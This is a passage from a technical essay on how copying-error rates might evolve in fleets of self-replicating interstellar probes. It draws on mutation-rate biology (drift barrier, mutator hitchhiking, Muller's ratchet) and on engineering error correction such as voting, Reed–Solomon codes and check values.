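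Wei and colleagues also respond to a 2021 study in which Liu and Zhang claimed to have refuted the drift-barrier hypothesis. Liu and Zhang studied natural yeast strains and strains that had accumulated mutations in the laboratory. Ten of the 13 laboratory strains had mutation rates about 30% higher than their ancestor's, and those whose rates fell did so by an average of 23%. Wei and colleagues reply that the hypothesis predicts that rates will fluctuate above and below the barrier in this way, and that the experiment used a repair-deficient ancestor, which produced an unnatural mix of mutations.

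Whoever is right about yeast, the numbers are some evidence for two assumptions behind the barrier, that random mutations can change an error rate mildly, without wrecking the copying system, and that more of them raise the rate than lower it. With only 13 strains, though, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time even if rises and falls were equally likely.

### Mutators that spread with helpful errors

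In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, mutation rates changed most in populations that received fresh medium only every ten days. These populations stayed large, but the mutation rate of the normal strain rose to an average of 121 times its original level. Faults in mismatch repair appeared in four populations, in one case within 59 generations. Similar populations fed every hundred days showed little change. Wei and colleagues say the drift barrier cannot fully explain this, because the populations fed least often should have had the smaller Ne.

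They attribute this to hitchhiking, in which a mutator spreads along with a helpful mutation it has produced. According to the theory they cite, hitchhiking happens most readily when conditions fluctuate at an intermediate pace.

Hitchhiking can reverse the effect of population size. Raynes, Wylie and colleagues (2018), in *Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size*, assume that a mutator takes over either by luck, despite its harmful errors, or by producing a helpful error that takes over. In a clonal population, the mutator does better than a variant with no effect only if the population exceeds a critical size of about

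N ≈ Ud / (P × Ub),

where Ud and Ub are the rates of harmful and helpful errors, and P is the chance that a helpful error, once made, takes over. If one error in a hundred is helpful and gives a 10% advantage, P is about 0.18 and the critical size is about 550.

Below that size, the mutator does worse than a variant with no effect, because it rarely produces a helpful error and spreads with it, while its harmful errors still reduce its chance of spreading. Drift outweighs this harm only in much smaller populations. If normal copying makes one harmful error per 10,000 copies and the mutator raises the error rate a hundredfold, the population has to be well below a hundred for drift to outweigh the harm.

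Raynes and colleagues tested this with yeast. They mixed equal numbers of normal cells and mutators, which made about 20 times as many errors, and let them compete for 225 to 250 generations. The populations differed in how many cells went into each fresh culture.

| Cells transferred | Contests | Mutator won | Mutator lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 276 | 162 | 25 |
| About 80 | 275 | 112 | 124 |
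| About 20 | 273 | 53 | 208 |

In the populations that went through bottlenecks of 8,000 cells, all the winning mutators tested were fitter than their ancestors, as expected from hitchhiking. In the smallest populations, some winning mutators were no fitter and had probably won by luck. Raynes and Weinreich, in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, found in simulations that neither the strength nor the direction of selection on a mutator depended on how common it was at the start. This suggests that starting the contests with mutators as half the population did not bias the results, even though real mutators start out rare.

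The derivation of the drift barrier leaves out helpful errors, so these results do not refute it, but they do mean that a large Ne may fail to keep copying accurate while a population is still adapting. The mutators' advantage seems to be temporary. In the simulations in *Evolution of clonal populations approaching a fitness peak*, a mutator's chance of taking over fell as the population adapted to fixed conditions, but this trend could reverse when the best design kept changing. A temporary advantage would help explain why mutators can win so often in new laboratory environments even though species with a large Ne have low mutation rates over the long run.

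### Migration and expansion

If small populations select against mutators, dividing a large population into small ones might keep mutators out. Raynes, Sniegowski and Weinreich (2019) found in *Migration promotes mutator alleles in subdivided populations* that migration can undo this protection. They simulated 1,200 individuals divided into 3, 6 or 24 local populations. When individuals migrated freely between these populations, mutators that began as half the total took over about 71% of the time, as they did in a single mixed population.

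Mutators won at least as often when migration was rare. With six isolated groups of 200, they had only about a 29% chance of taking over any one group, but an 87% chance of taking over at least one. Wherever they took over, they kept acquiring helpful mutations faster than the accurate copiers elsewhere, and their descendants usually spread to the other groups eventually, though this took longer than with frequent migration.

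An experiment with yeast supported the main point. The researchers passed only about 20 cells from each culture to the next, a number at which mutators usually lose. But when they mixed the cells of several cultures at every transfer, mutators won in half of the 24 sets of four cultures, 15 of the 16 sets of six, and all eight sets of twelve. When sets of six mixed only about every 61 generations, mutators still won in 14 of 16, taking an average of 263 generations. When they mixed about every 122 generations, mutators won in 13 of 16, taking an average of 280. The average was 172 generations when the cultures mixed at every transfer.

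A fleet of a million small, loosely connected systems resembles this arrangement, and its isolation would not protect it from mutators if helpful errors were common. But migration does not always favour mutators. In the two-patch model of *Mutators in space* (2004), more migration between patches made mutators rarer when the environment changed slowly or moderately, and more common only when it changed fast.

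Cobben, Mitesser and Kubisch (2017), in *Evolving mutation rate advances the invasion speed of a sexual species*, simulated a species spreading across a landscape of 250 columns, each slightly warmer than the last. Three inherited traits could evolve: the temperature at which an individual survived best, its tendency to move, and its mutation rate. The mutation rate rose as the species expanded. It fell again once the landscape was full, because most new mutations then left individuals less suited to where they lived.

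The higher mutation rate helped the species spread, so its rise was not just a side effect of weak selection at the frontier. When the researchers held the rate low, the species spread more slowly. The rate still rose, though by less, when 90% of mutations were lethal. The rise is striking in a sexual species, because recombination tends to separate mutators from the helpful mutations they produce.

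But the model makes helpful mutations very common. Each mutation that doesn't kill raises or lowers an inherited value, such as preferred temperature, by a random amount, and both directions are equally likely. So when a species moves into warmer places, about half of these changes to its preferred temperature are in the useful direction. A random change to a digit in a probe's blueprint is much less likely to be an improvement.

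### When would probes have helpful errors?

Mutators have all these advantages only if some errors are helpful. Raynes and colleagues note that without helpful errors, indirect selection always favours lower error rates. "Helpful" here means only that the error lets a probe leave more descendants, which its builders may not want at all.

Suppose first that a probe's design is good and that one error in a million helps, giving a 1% advantage. The formula of Raynes and colleagues then gives a critical population size of about 50 million. A system of a thousand probes is far below this, but a well-mixed fleet of a billion is above it, so hitchhiking might seem to threaten the fleet.

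The formula assumes, however, that a mutator's lineage lasts long enough to make an error. At the designed rate this is very unlikely. A full fleet of a billion probes copying itself for 10⁴ generations would make about 0.01 harmful errors. Even a mutator that raised the rate a hundred-million-fold, to 10⁻⁷, and filled a whole system would cause only about one harmful error in that time. It would have to fill all million systems to produce one helpful error, which would have about a 2% chance of taking over.

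Probes might have more helpful errors than this if their builders had misjudged the conditions at other stars. Ores and radiation would differ between star systems, and a changed setting in the blueprint could suit some of them better than the original. Builders could make helpful errors rarer by programming probes to adjust to local conditions without changing the blueprint. An unforeseen defect that destroyed most of the fleet would be worse, because only probes with an altered blueprint could survive, and mutators would be most likely to have one. *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue* describes this effect in living populations that escape extinction by adapting.

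The safety features that builders add are probably a larger source of helpful errors. A quota on daughters, a limit on the number of generations or an instruction to wait for company all reduce the number of descendants a probe leaves. Bacteria have had no selective pressure to evolve such restraints, but an error that disabled one in a probe would be a large advantage. Suppose an error in any of 10⁵ of the 10¹⁰ functional bits would disable a restraint. One error in 100,000 would then be helpful, and a full fleet with an error rate of 10⁻⁸ would produce about one such error in 10⁴ generations.

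That is ten million times the designed rate, so hitchhiking could hardly start the decline of an accurate fleet. It could speed up the decline once other causes had raised the error rate that far. The probes that copied least accurately would then be the most likely to lose a restraint, and their descendants would carry both faults to every system they settled.

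## How low could designers set the error rate?

The example fleet's designed error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per blueprint is about 10⁻²⁵ per bit. No memory chip or reading head is that reliable, but digital systems can reach such rates by storing extra information alongside the data, which lets a computer find and correct errors before it copies the data again.

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, put the typical error rate in spacecraft communications at 10⁻⁶ per bit and say that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹. They give these round figures without reporting measurements, but they will do as starting points. One unprotected copy of the 10¹⁰-bit blueprint would contain about 10,000 errors at the higher rate and ten at the lower.

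### Voting among copies

The simplest protection is to store the blueprint three times and use the majority value for each bit. Let p be the chance that a bit is wrong in one copy, and suppose the copies fail independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, with probability p³. When p is small, the total is about 3p², so a raw error rate of 10⁻⁹ becomes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

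With five copies, three have to be wrong for an error to get through, and the chance of that is about 10p³. Each further pair of copies multiplies the error rate by slightly less than 4p, so the error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, while storage grows only linearly. The table counts every wrong bit as harmful.

| Copies | Storage (gigabytes) | Errors per blueprint if p = 10⁻⁶ | Errors per blueprint if p = 10⁻⁹ |
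|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 6.25 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 7 | 8.75 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 9 | 11.25 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³³ |

Five copies are enough to reach the designed rate if p is 10⁻⁹, and nine are enough if p is 10⁻⁶.

A probe may store its blueprint for decades, so how often it votes also matters. Suppose each bit has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day, roughly a figure quoted for ordinary computer memory. If a probe with three copies votes only once, after fifty years, the result contains about 0.001 errors on average. If it votes every day and rewrites any copy that differs from the result, two copies of the same bit have to flip on the same day to cause an error, and the average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Five copies and a daily vote lower it to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

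### Codes and check values

An error-correcting code needs less storage than whole extra copies to reach the same accuracy. It adds a few check digits to each block of data, chosen so that any two valid blocks differ in many places. A block with a few wrong digits is then still closer to the original than to any other valid block, so a computer can recover the original.

Ellery and Eiben describe a Reed–Solomon code, part of the recommended standard for spacecraft telemetry, that turns 223 bytes of data into a block of 255. It can repair any 16 wrong bytes in the block. At a raw error rate of 10⁻⁶ per bit, the chance of 17 or more wrong bytes is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ per block, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ for the whole blueprint. The code takes 14% more storage, whereas nine full copies take 800% more and only reduce the error rate to 10⁻¹⁸ per blueprint. Even if one raw bit in 10,000 were wrong, the code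 would leave an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ per blueprint. It can also handle bursts of errors, since a scratch that ruins a hundred adjacent bits damages at most 14 bytes.

A check value detects errors but can't repair them. Suppose a computer calculates a 256-bit number, which takes up only 32 bytes, from the whole blueprint, using a rule that gives an unrelated number if even one bit changes. The probability that a randomly corrupted blueprint gives the correct number is then 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

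When a check fails, the probe has to copy again. With ten errors per raw copy, only about one copy in 22,000 would be free of errors, so a single check value for the whole blueprint would mean a great deal of recopying. If designers divided the blueprint into 10,000 sections, each with its own check value, only one section in a thousand would need a second attempt. The check values would take up 320 kilobytes in total.

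The builders can calculate these values once, before launch, and give every probe the same ones. A probe ten thousand generations later can compare its blueprint with the original instead of with its parent's. Small errors can't build up one at a time, because the first one makes the comparison fail.

The extra storage could weigh very little. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how a civilisation might send replicating probes to other galaxies, cite a demonstration of DNA storage at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, a million copies of the example blueprint would weigh about 17 millionths of a gram, not counting the equipment to read them. In discussing storage, they consider capacity but do not estimate copying errors.

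### Voters that fail

The circuit that counts the votes can fail too, and a second circuit to check the first has the same problem. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) recounts von Neumann's answer, published in 1956. He replaced each unreliable component with a bundle of copies, and did the same to the components that take the vote. If each level of voting turns an error rate of ε into cε², where c is a constant that depends on the circuit, then after k levels the rate is

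(1/c)(cε)^(2^k).

With c equal to 3 and an initial error rate of one in a thousand, one level gives a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, two give 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and three give 2 × 10⁻²¹. Extra levels help only if the components' initial error rate is below a threshold, which is 1/c in this formula. Above it, extra levels increase the error rate.

The same method protects the calculations a probe needs to run its checks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider whether advanced AI could keep an institution's goals unchanged for extremely long periods. They explain that a computer can split a calculation into parts, run each part several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. They conclude that error correction can "virtually eliminate" small hardware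 errors, but they support this with scaling laws and do not give an error rate.

### Faults that the copies share

All these calculations assume that faults strike independently. Finnveden and colleagues consider that fair for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer. The real error rate is closer to a sum:

U ≈ (rate from independent faults) + (rate from shared faults).

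Storing extra copies reduces the first term but not the second. If a shared fault puts a harmful error into the daughter's blueprint in one of every billion copying acts, U is about 10⁻⁹ whether the probe stores five copies or five thousand.

Shared faults can defeat both voting and checking. If one faulty head reads all three copies, it will give the same wrong digit each time, and the vote will accept it. A bug might make the checking routine skip a section. A program might alter the blueprint and then recalculate the check value to match, so that the corrupted file passes the check.

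Triple redundancy can lower the error rate far less in practice than the formula 3p² predicts. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem*, Sterpone and Violante found in 2005 that up to 13% of radiation-induced bit flips could escape triple redundancy in a type of reprogrammable chip, because the flips corrupted the memory that defined the chip's circuits. If 13% of faults escape, triple redundancy lowers the error rate about eightfold, whereas the formula gives a factor of 300 million for a raw error rate p of 10⁻⁹.

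Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how correlation between copies affects the risk of losing them all. If half of ten copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent, the set is as safe as six independent copies. A few more copies can therefore make up for partial correlation. But they expect risks that affect all copies identically to dominate in practice, including faults in the system that finds and replaces damaged copies. Builders can duplicate that system too, which adds complexity, until outside dangers or flaws in the overall design become the main risk.

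Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic because events that cause many errors at once are rare and usually noticeable, so an institution can keep copies in distant places and replace any that are damaged. This works well against meteors but less well against software faults, which can damage data "quickly and untraceably" (LibreTexts, *Applying Redundancy to Software and Data*). Software faults have to be detected and the process stopped before the next write to permanent storage. In a probe, that would mean checking a new blueprint before writing any of it to the daughter's permanent memory. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) call this kind of measure error containment.

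Comparing probes with one another helps catch faults that affect only one of them. Neighbours could exchange their 32-byte check values by radio, even between stars. But if a single founder settled the system, every probe there has inherited any error the founder carried, and their check values will agree. Only a value from another lineage, or the builders' original, would expose the error.

### Could anyone confirm the figure?

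Wiley argues from experience that engineered copying is safe. He writes that the world's computers copy bits an incomprehensible number of times every second, yet the rate of errors that go undetected and uncorrected is negligible. He gives no number for that rate, and undetected errors are hard to count.

Builders could at least test the copying system before launch. A million computers, each making and checking one copy of the blueprint every ten seconds, would finish a billion copies in about three hours. If an independent comparison found no errors that had escaped the checks, the builders could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 × 10⁻⁹. A year of clean results would bring the limit down to about 10⁻¹². Showing that the rate was below 10⁻¹⁵ would take about a thousand years.

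So direct testing could plausibly confirm a rate about a thousand times below the drift barrier of a well-mixed fleet, but the builders would have to rely on calculation to support a rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Testing new computers also provides little evidence of how the same system would perform after decades of radiation. The builders could damage parts on purpose and measure how often each check misses an error, but to multiply the results they would again have to assume that the checks fail independently.

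### When a hardware fault becomes heritable

A fault in one probe's checker passes to its descendants only if it changes the blueprint from which they are built, and several things have to go wrong for that to happen.

Suppose a probe's checker fails and its copying unit then makes a mistake in the daughter's blueprint. The parent accepts the bad copy. But the parent built the daughter's hardware from a sound blueprint, so the daughter has a working checker. If the daughter tests its blueprint against the builders' original value before building anything, it finds the error and can request a new copy. The error survives only if the daughter's checker is also broken.

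If faults are independent, fairly ordinary reliability would be enough. If each of the two checkers has failed in one probe in a million, and one finished copy in a thousand contains a harmful error, both checkers will have failed when a harmful error occurs only once in 10¹⁵ copies. But a worn machine tool in the parent's factory could make every checker defective, including the replacement parts for the parent's own checker, and the two failures would then no longer be independent.

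Errors could also enter the blueprint if probes are allowed to edit it. Ellery and Eiben, who are designing a self-replicating machine for the Moon, plan to control it with neural networks whose settings are fixed in advance, so that it can't learn unwanted behaviour. They acknowledge that each machine's settings will need some adjustment, because no two manufactured circuits are quite alike. If a probe saved such adjustments in its blueprint and updated the check value to match, all its descendants would inherit an adjustment made for a defect that only it had. Builders could avoid this by keeping the adjustments in a separate file that probes don't pass on to their daughters.

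### Does Kowald's error catastrophe apply to the blueprint?

Hardware can also pass on its faults directly, because machines make the machines that make the next probe. Kowald describes the resulting decline, which in his toy model slows the expansion long before stopping it. Damaged probes take longer to replicate, so the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000.

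Kowald argues on economic grounds that builders would accept this decline. He assumes that in every civilisation individuals have finite lifespans and projects compete for finite resources, so builders want probes that replicate quickly. A very inaccurate factory is slow because its own machines work badly, while a very accurate one needs better machines and more inspections and rejects more parts, so the fastest design lies somewhere between. Kowald thinks this design is less accurate than indefinite replication requires, and he expects builders to add only as much accuracy as their short-term plans need.

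The assumption about lifespans is open to doubt. Ellery points out that any species that outlives its star will eventually have to migrate, which gives it a reason to explore even if its living members won't benefit. Kowald's explanation for why no probes have reached us also has to hold for every civilisation, so a single patient one could undermine it.

For the blueprint, the more important weakness is how much effort Kowald assumes accuracy takes. His trade-off is plausible for bearings and furnaces, where each gain in precision takes better tools and more time, but a digital blueprint can be made far more accurate with little extra storage or computing. The Reed–Solomon code cuts the error rate from 10,000 per copy to 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ with 14% more storage. Checking 1.25 gigabytes takes a present-day computer seconds, while Kowald's probes need 500 years to replicate. Even builders who cared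 only about the first few generations would need strong error correction, because ten or more errors in every copy could ruin their probes within that time. Extending that protection from ten generations to ten thousand would take hardly any more effort.

Kowald's argument therefore doesn't show, and he doesn't claim, that builders would accept a high error rate in the blueprint. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes and a cap on generations would rule out Kowald's catastrophe, but the codes protect only the blueprint, not the parts made from it. Ellery's separate suggestion of precision measurement and calibration does answer Kowald. A probe can recreate its standards of length and time anywhere, since the speed of light and the frequency of caesium atoms are the same at every star. It can then calibrate its gauges against those standards instead of copying its parent's gauges, so errors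 in them need not accumulate.

### Memory made from asteroids

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, questions whether probes could build their hardware at all. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making those linings requires other furnaces. Early designers assumed a machine could produce 90 to 96% of its own parts, but the remainder includes semiconductors, sensors and precision bearings, which are the hardest to make. We also have almost no experience with machines that last longer than about fifty years, and Marinko notes that repair systems age too.

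If he is right, there may be no fleet for the drift barrier to apply to. He isn't writing about copying errors, but his doubts are also relevant to the error rate of any probe that does get built. A probe that couldn't make semiconductors couldn't make memory chips, and might have to use a cruder kind of memory.

Ellery and Eiben chose magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a small ring of ferrite, for their lunar machine. If each ring and its wiring weighed a milligram, one copy of the example blueprint would weigh ten tonnes, and nine copies would weigh ninety. Kowald's argument about resources would then have some force against voting among whole copies, but much less against the Reed–Solomon code. That code would add only 1.4 tonnes and could tolerate memory a hundred times less reliable than the spacecraft links that Ellery and Eiben describe.

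Ageing is harder to deal with because memory units made by the same process at the same time are likely to wear out together, and a daily vote doesn't help once most of the copies have faded. The usual solution is to move the data to new hardware before the old hardware wears out. A probe between stars has no ore to make new hardware from, so it has to carry enough spares for the voyage, and the spares also age.

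### Can coding stop evolution?

Ellery and Eiben make the most direct case for using error correction to prevent evolution. They propose five stored copies with voting, plus several layers of codes, each applied to the output of the last. They say this nesting can make the error rate arbitrarily low but requires more memory. They would give the same protection to a counter that limits the number of generations.

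The arithmetic supports them for the first probes, at least for independent faults, but they are more cautious about the long run. In one interpretation they offer, error correction has "slowed evolution rather than halted it", because errors will eventually arise if the population outgrows its limit. They also say that evolutionary divergence seems inevitable in a growing population of replicators, and they add other safeguards. Their machine depends on sodium and chlorine from Earth and on metals from a central store on the Moon, so people could stop it by cutting off either supply. Interstellar probes would have no such supply line, so they would have to rely more on error-correcting codes.

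They also mention the possibility of a replicator in which every mutation prevents further copying. Harmful errors would still occur, but none would be inherited. This is close to Tipler's idea of restrictions so deep that no mutant could function. Builders might come close to this by encrypting the blueprint, so that one wrong digit turned a whole section into nonsense when the probe decoded it. Encryption would not stop an error that arose after decoding if the probe then encrypted the altered version and passed it on.

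Their target error rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per bit. For a blueprint of 10¹⁰ bits, that is 10⁻⁵ errors per copy, ten billion times the 10⁻¹⁵ errors per copy assumed in the example fleet's design.

### The designed rate and the floors

Whether a fleet starts below its drift barrier depends on which of these rates its builders achieve and on the fleet's structure. The table compares both rates with the floors estimated earlier for the example fleet. The floor for the frontier is 1/Ne for a chain of single founders. That estimate is probably too low, because selection there may not act until probes are close to failing altogether.

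Shared faults could narrow these gaps. One harmful shared fault per billion copies would raise the fleet's error rate to the theoretical floor for a well-mixed population. To reach the floor for sealed systems, the rate would have to be one per thousand, and a test lasting less than a second on the million computers would probably reveal a fault that common.

| Population | Floor (harmful errors per copy) | Assumed designed rate, 10⁻¹⁵ per blueprint | Ellery and Eiben's target, 10⁻⁵ per blueprint |
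|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed fleet, by theory | 10⁻⁹ | A million times lower | 10,000 times higher |
| Well-mixed fleet, extrapolated from living species | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 billion times lower | 5 times lower |
| Sealed systems of a thousand probes | 10⁻³ | A trillion times lower | 100 times lower |
| Frontier settled by single founders | 0.2 or more | At least 200 trillion times lower | At least 20,000 times lower |

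## How fast would an undefended error rate decay?

The example fleet starts with a designed error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, a million times below the drift barrier of a well-mixed population, so selection would not remove a probe that copied ten times less accurately than the rest. But such a probe can arise only if a copying error falls in the part of the blueprint that describes the copying and checking machinery and gets past that machinery's checks. A low error rate makes such errors rare, which delays the decay.

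The drift barrier describes an equilibrium, so we can't use it to work out how long the delay lasts. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, a review of mutation in animals, states the hypothesis as a prediction about species "at equilibrium". Many living species have had a long time to approach equilibrium. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates that about 2.9 billion generations separate baker's yeast from a close wild relative, while the longest lineage in the example fleet has 10⁴ generations.

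### The supply of faults

Let f be the chance that making one copy introduces a heritable fault that weakens checking. When f is small, a lineage of G generations picks up such a fault with probability about fG. If the whole fleet makes M copies, about fM such faults should occur, the first after about 1/f copies.

Suppose that 1% of harmful errors strike the checker, which makes f 10⁻¹⁷ at the designed rate. A lineage of 10⁴ generations then has a 10⁻¹³ chance of a fault, and the chance that any of the billion probes is built with a new one is 10⁻⁸. If every probe in the full fleet copies itself once per generation, the first fault is expected after 10¹⁷ copies, or 10⁸ generations. At fifty years per generation, that is 5 billion years, slightly longer than the Earth has existed.

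The figure of 1% is a guess, but estimates from bacteria suggest it isn't too low. Jain and Nagar (2012), in *Fixation of mutators in asexual populations*, cite estimates that a normal *E. coli* cell produces a mutator once every one to ten million divisions, and they use a harmful mutation rate of about one in 500. At those rates, roughly one harmful mutation in 2,000 to 20,000 creates a mutator. Experiments may miss the weakest mutators, and a probe might devote more of its blueprint to checking than a bacterium does.

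The designed rate is a much larger source of doubt, because the builders could support it only by calculation. If a fault shared by all the checks let through one harmful error per billion copies, U would be 10⁻⁹ and f would be 10⁻¹¹, a million times higher than before. The table gives the expected number of checker faults for the designed rate and this higher one. It also includes a second fleet, from *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012), which proposes exploring every star system in the Galaxy in about ten million years. These probes hop up to 100 light-years at a time, so they need only about 1,000 generations, but Barlow expects them to build about 4 × 10¹¹ replicators.

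| | Copies | Faults if f = 10⁻¹⁷ | Faults if f = 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lineage in Barlow's fleet | 10³ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| One lineage in the example fleet | 10⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Building the example fleet | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| Building Barlow's fleet | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| Keeping the example fleet full for 10⁴ generations | 10¹³ | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |

A single lineage is safe in both columns, but the safety of the whole fleet depends on f. At the higher value of f, a full example fleet would produce its first checker fault after about a hundred generations, or 5,000 years. For no fault to be expected over 10⁴ generations at full size, f must be below 10⁻¹³, and so U must be below about 10⁻¹¹.

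Barlow repeats Wiley's comparison with human cell division, but the comparison covers only M, the number of copies. Barlow's fleet would make 25,000 times fewer copies than a human body. If each copy were 25,000 times more likely to break a checker, the number of faults would be the same.

He also suggests a way to reduce M. Once the probes had explored about a million systems, each colony that sends out probes would launch only about ten that could replicate and explore the other nearby stars with probes that could not. He estimates that this would cut the number of full replications about a thousandfold. At the higher f, the expected number of faults would fall from 4 to 0.004. The risk to any one lineage would stay the same, since each would still go through as many generations.

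### From one fault to a takeover

Most faults would soon disappear, even without selection. A new mutator has not yet made any extra errors, so at first its survival depends on luck. Wylie, Ghim and colleagues note in *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations* that drift eliminates such a variant with probability 1 − 1/N, on average within about ln N generations. In a system of a thousand probes, 999 out of 1,000 new mutators would die out, typically within about seven generations.

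A larger population produces more mutators, but each is less likely to take over, and the two effects cancel. N probes produce fN new mutators per generation, and each takes over with a probability of 1/N, so takeovers occur at a rate of f per generation. In a fuller calculation, Jain and Nagar also find that mutators take over after about 1/f generations for any N well below 1/(2ΔU), where ΔU is again the number of extra harmful errors that the mutator causes per copy.

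For a well-mixed example fleet, 1/f is 10¹⁷ generations, or more than 300 million times the age of the universe. Even if f were 10⁻¹¹, a takeover of the whole fleet would take about 5 trillion years. The drift barrier may therefore correctly describe where the fleet's error rate would end up without affecting anything the fleet does.

Each sealed system has the same average wait before mutators take over, but with a million systems, the first takeover would come much sooner than that average. At an f of 10⁻¹⁷, it would come after about 10¹¹ generations. At an f of 10⁻¹¹, it would come after about 10⁵ generations, or 5 million years, with a 10% chance that it happens within the first 10⁴ generations.

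### The mutation-rate ratchet

A mutator makes further faults more likely, including faults in what remains of its checker. Suppose the first fault disables a whole layer of checks and raises U from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The mutator's disadvantage is one part in a million, which drift outweighs wherever Ne is below a million. This is true of every sealed system in the example fleet and of a frontier settled by single founders. If 1% of errors still affect the checker, f rises to 10⁻⁸. A system full of these mutators would produce its next checker fault after about 100,000 generations, compared with 10¹⁴ for a system of sound probes.

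The process resembles Muller's ratchet, the gradual build-up of harmful mutations in clonal populations. Sometimes all the members with the fewest harmful mutations die out by chance. If reverse mutations are too rare to matter, the population can't recreate them, and the smallest number of harmful mutations that any member carries rises permanently. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* calls each such loss a click. In the mutation-rate ratchet, a click happens when a mutator takes over the population, which raises the error rate.

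Jain and Nagar cite two 2011 studies of this ratchet in populations where every mutation is harmful, one by Söderberg and Berg and the other by Lynch. Lynch found that the average wait between clicks is roughly constant while ΔU is far below 1/N, then grows exponentially at larger ΔU. Söderberg and Berg also found longer waits at higher mutation rates and for mutators that raise the rate by a larger factor.

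Those results assume that new mutators keep arising at the same rate. In a probe, f would rise along with U, so the early clicks would come faster and faster. When ΔU is well below s and f is very small, Jain and Nagar's formula for the average wait becomes

(1/f) × (exp(2NΔU) − 1) / (2NΔU).

The table applies it to a ratchet in which each click makes the error rate ten times higher and 1% of harmful errors can cause a click. Tenfold is a modest step, because known mutators raise the mutation rate by a factor of between 10 and 10,000 (Desai and Fisher, 2011, *The Balance Between Mutators and Nonmutators in Asexual Populations*).

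| Error rate before the click | Generations to the next click, well-mixed fleet of 10⁹ | Generations to the next click, one sealed system of 10³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | Never, in practice | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | Never, in practice | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | Never, in practice | 4 × 10¹¹ |

The ratchet stops at an error rate of about 10⁻⁹ in the well-mixed fleet and about 10⁻³ in the sealed system, because the next mutator would then do enough harm for selection to remove it. These rates are close to the floors estimated earlier, though the last figure for the sealed system is rough because ΔU is then nearly as large as s. In both cases the first click takes up about 90% of the total time, so a fleet that somehow lost one layer of checking soon after launch would decay to its floor much sooner.

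Copying errors could in principle lower the error rate again, but in a probe they rarely would. Jain and Nagar estimate that in *E. coli*, mutations that turn a mutator back into an accurate copier are about a thousandth as common as those that create mutators. If 1% of the example blueprint's 10¹⁰ functional bits describe the checker, an error in any of 10⁸ bits can damage it. Exactly undoing that damage means flipping the same bit back, which is a hundred million times less likely. A change elsewhere might compensate for the fault, though probably not often.

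### The version that selection drives

*Complete genetic linkage can subvert natural selection* (Gerrish, Colato and colleagues, 2007) describes a more dangerous ratchet, driven by hitchhiking. Because a mutator's harm is delayed, a second mutator can hitchhike in a lineage that already carries the first before selection responds, and the error rate may rise until it destroys the population.

According to Sniegowski's lecture slides, this happened in their simulations whenever mutators arose more often than antimutators and harmful mutations outnumbered helpful ones, as long as some mutations were helpful. The University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* calls extinction "by far the most probable outcome".

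Experiments support individual steps of the process better than the process as a whole. Sniegowski describes 30 populations of *E. coli* that already lacked a repair gene and evolved for about 900 generations. His group measured the mutation rates of five cells from each. Of the 150 cells, 14 had a higher rate than the ancestor, 34 had a lower rate and 102 had about the same rate. In one population all five cells had a higher rate, as expected after a second click of the ratchet, but in another all five had a lower rate. Together with the repair-deficient bacteria that became more accurate in Wei and colleagues' experiment, this is fairly strong evidence that the ratchet can reverse in cells with other ways to prevent errors.

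Helpful errors would be too rare to start this ratchet in an accurate fleet. A fragile copying system might also prevent it. The University of New Mexico's page suggests that fragile repair systems could explain why bacteria avoid the predicted extinction, since a mutator can't accumulate further faults if the next one kills it. Builders could make their probes fragile on purpose by designing the copying unit to work only if every check signals that it has run. Many faults that would otherwise create a mild mutator would then stop a probe from reproducing. A probe could still reproduce if a fault made a check signal success without running.

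### The typical probe and the worst branch

At an f of 10⁻¹¹, a lineage of 10⁴ generations has a one in ten million chance of carrying a checker fault. In a fleet of a billion such lineages, about 100 probes would carry one on average. Few fleets would have close to 100, because the average combines many fleets that have almost no faulty probes with a very few that have an enormous number. A fault that arises late affects only a few probes, while one that arises in an early founder might be inherited by 100 million.

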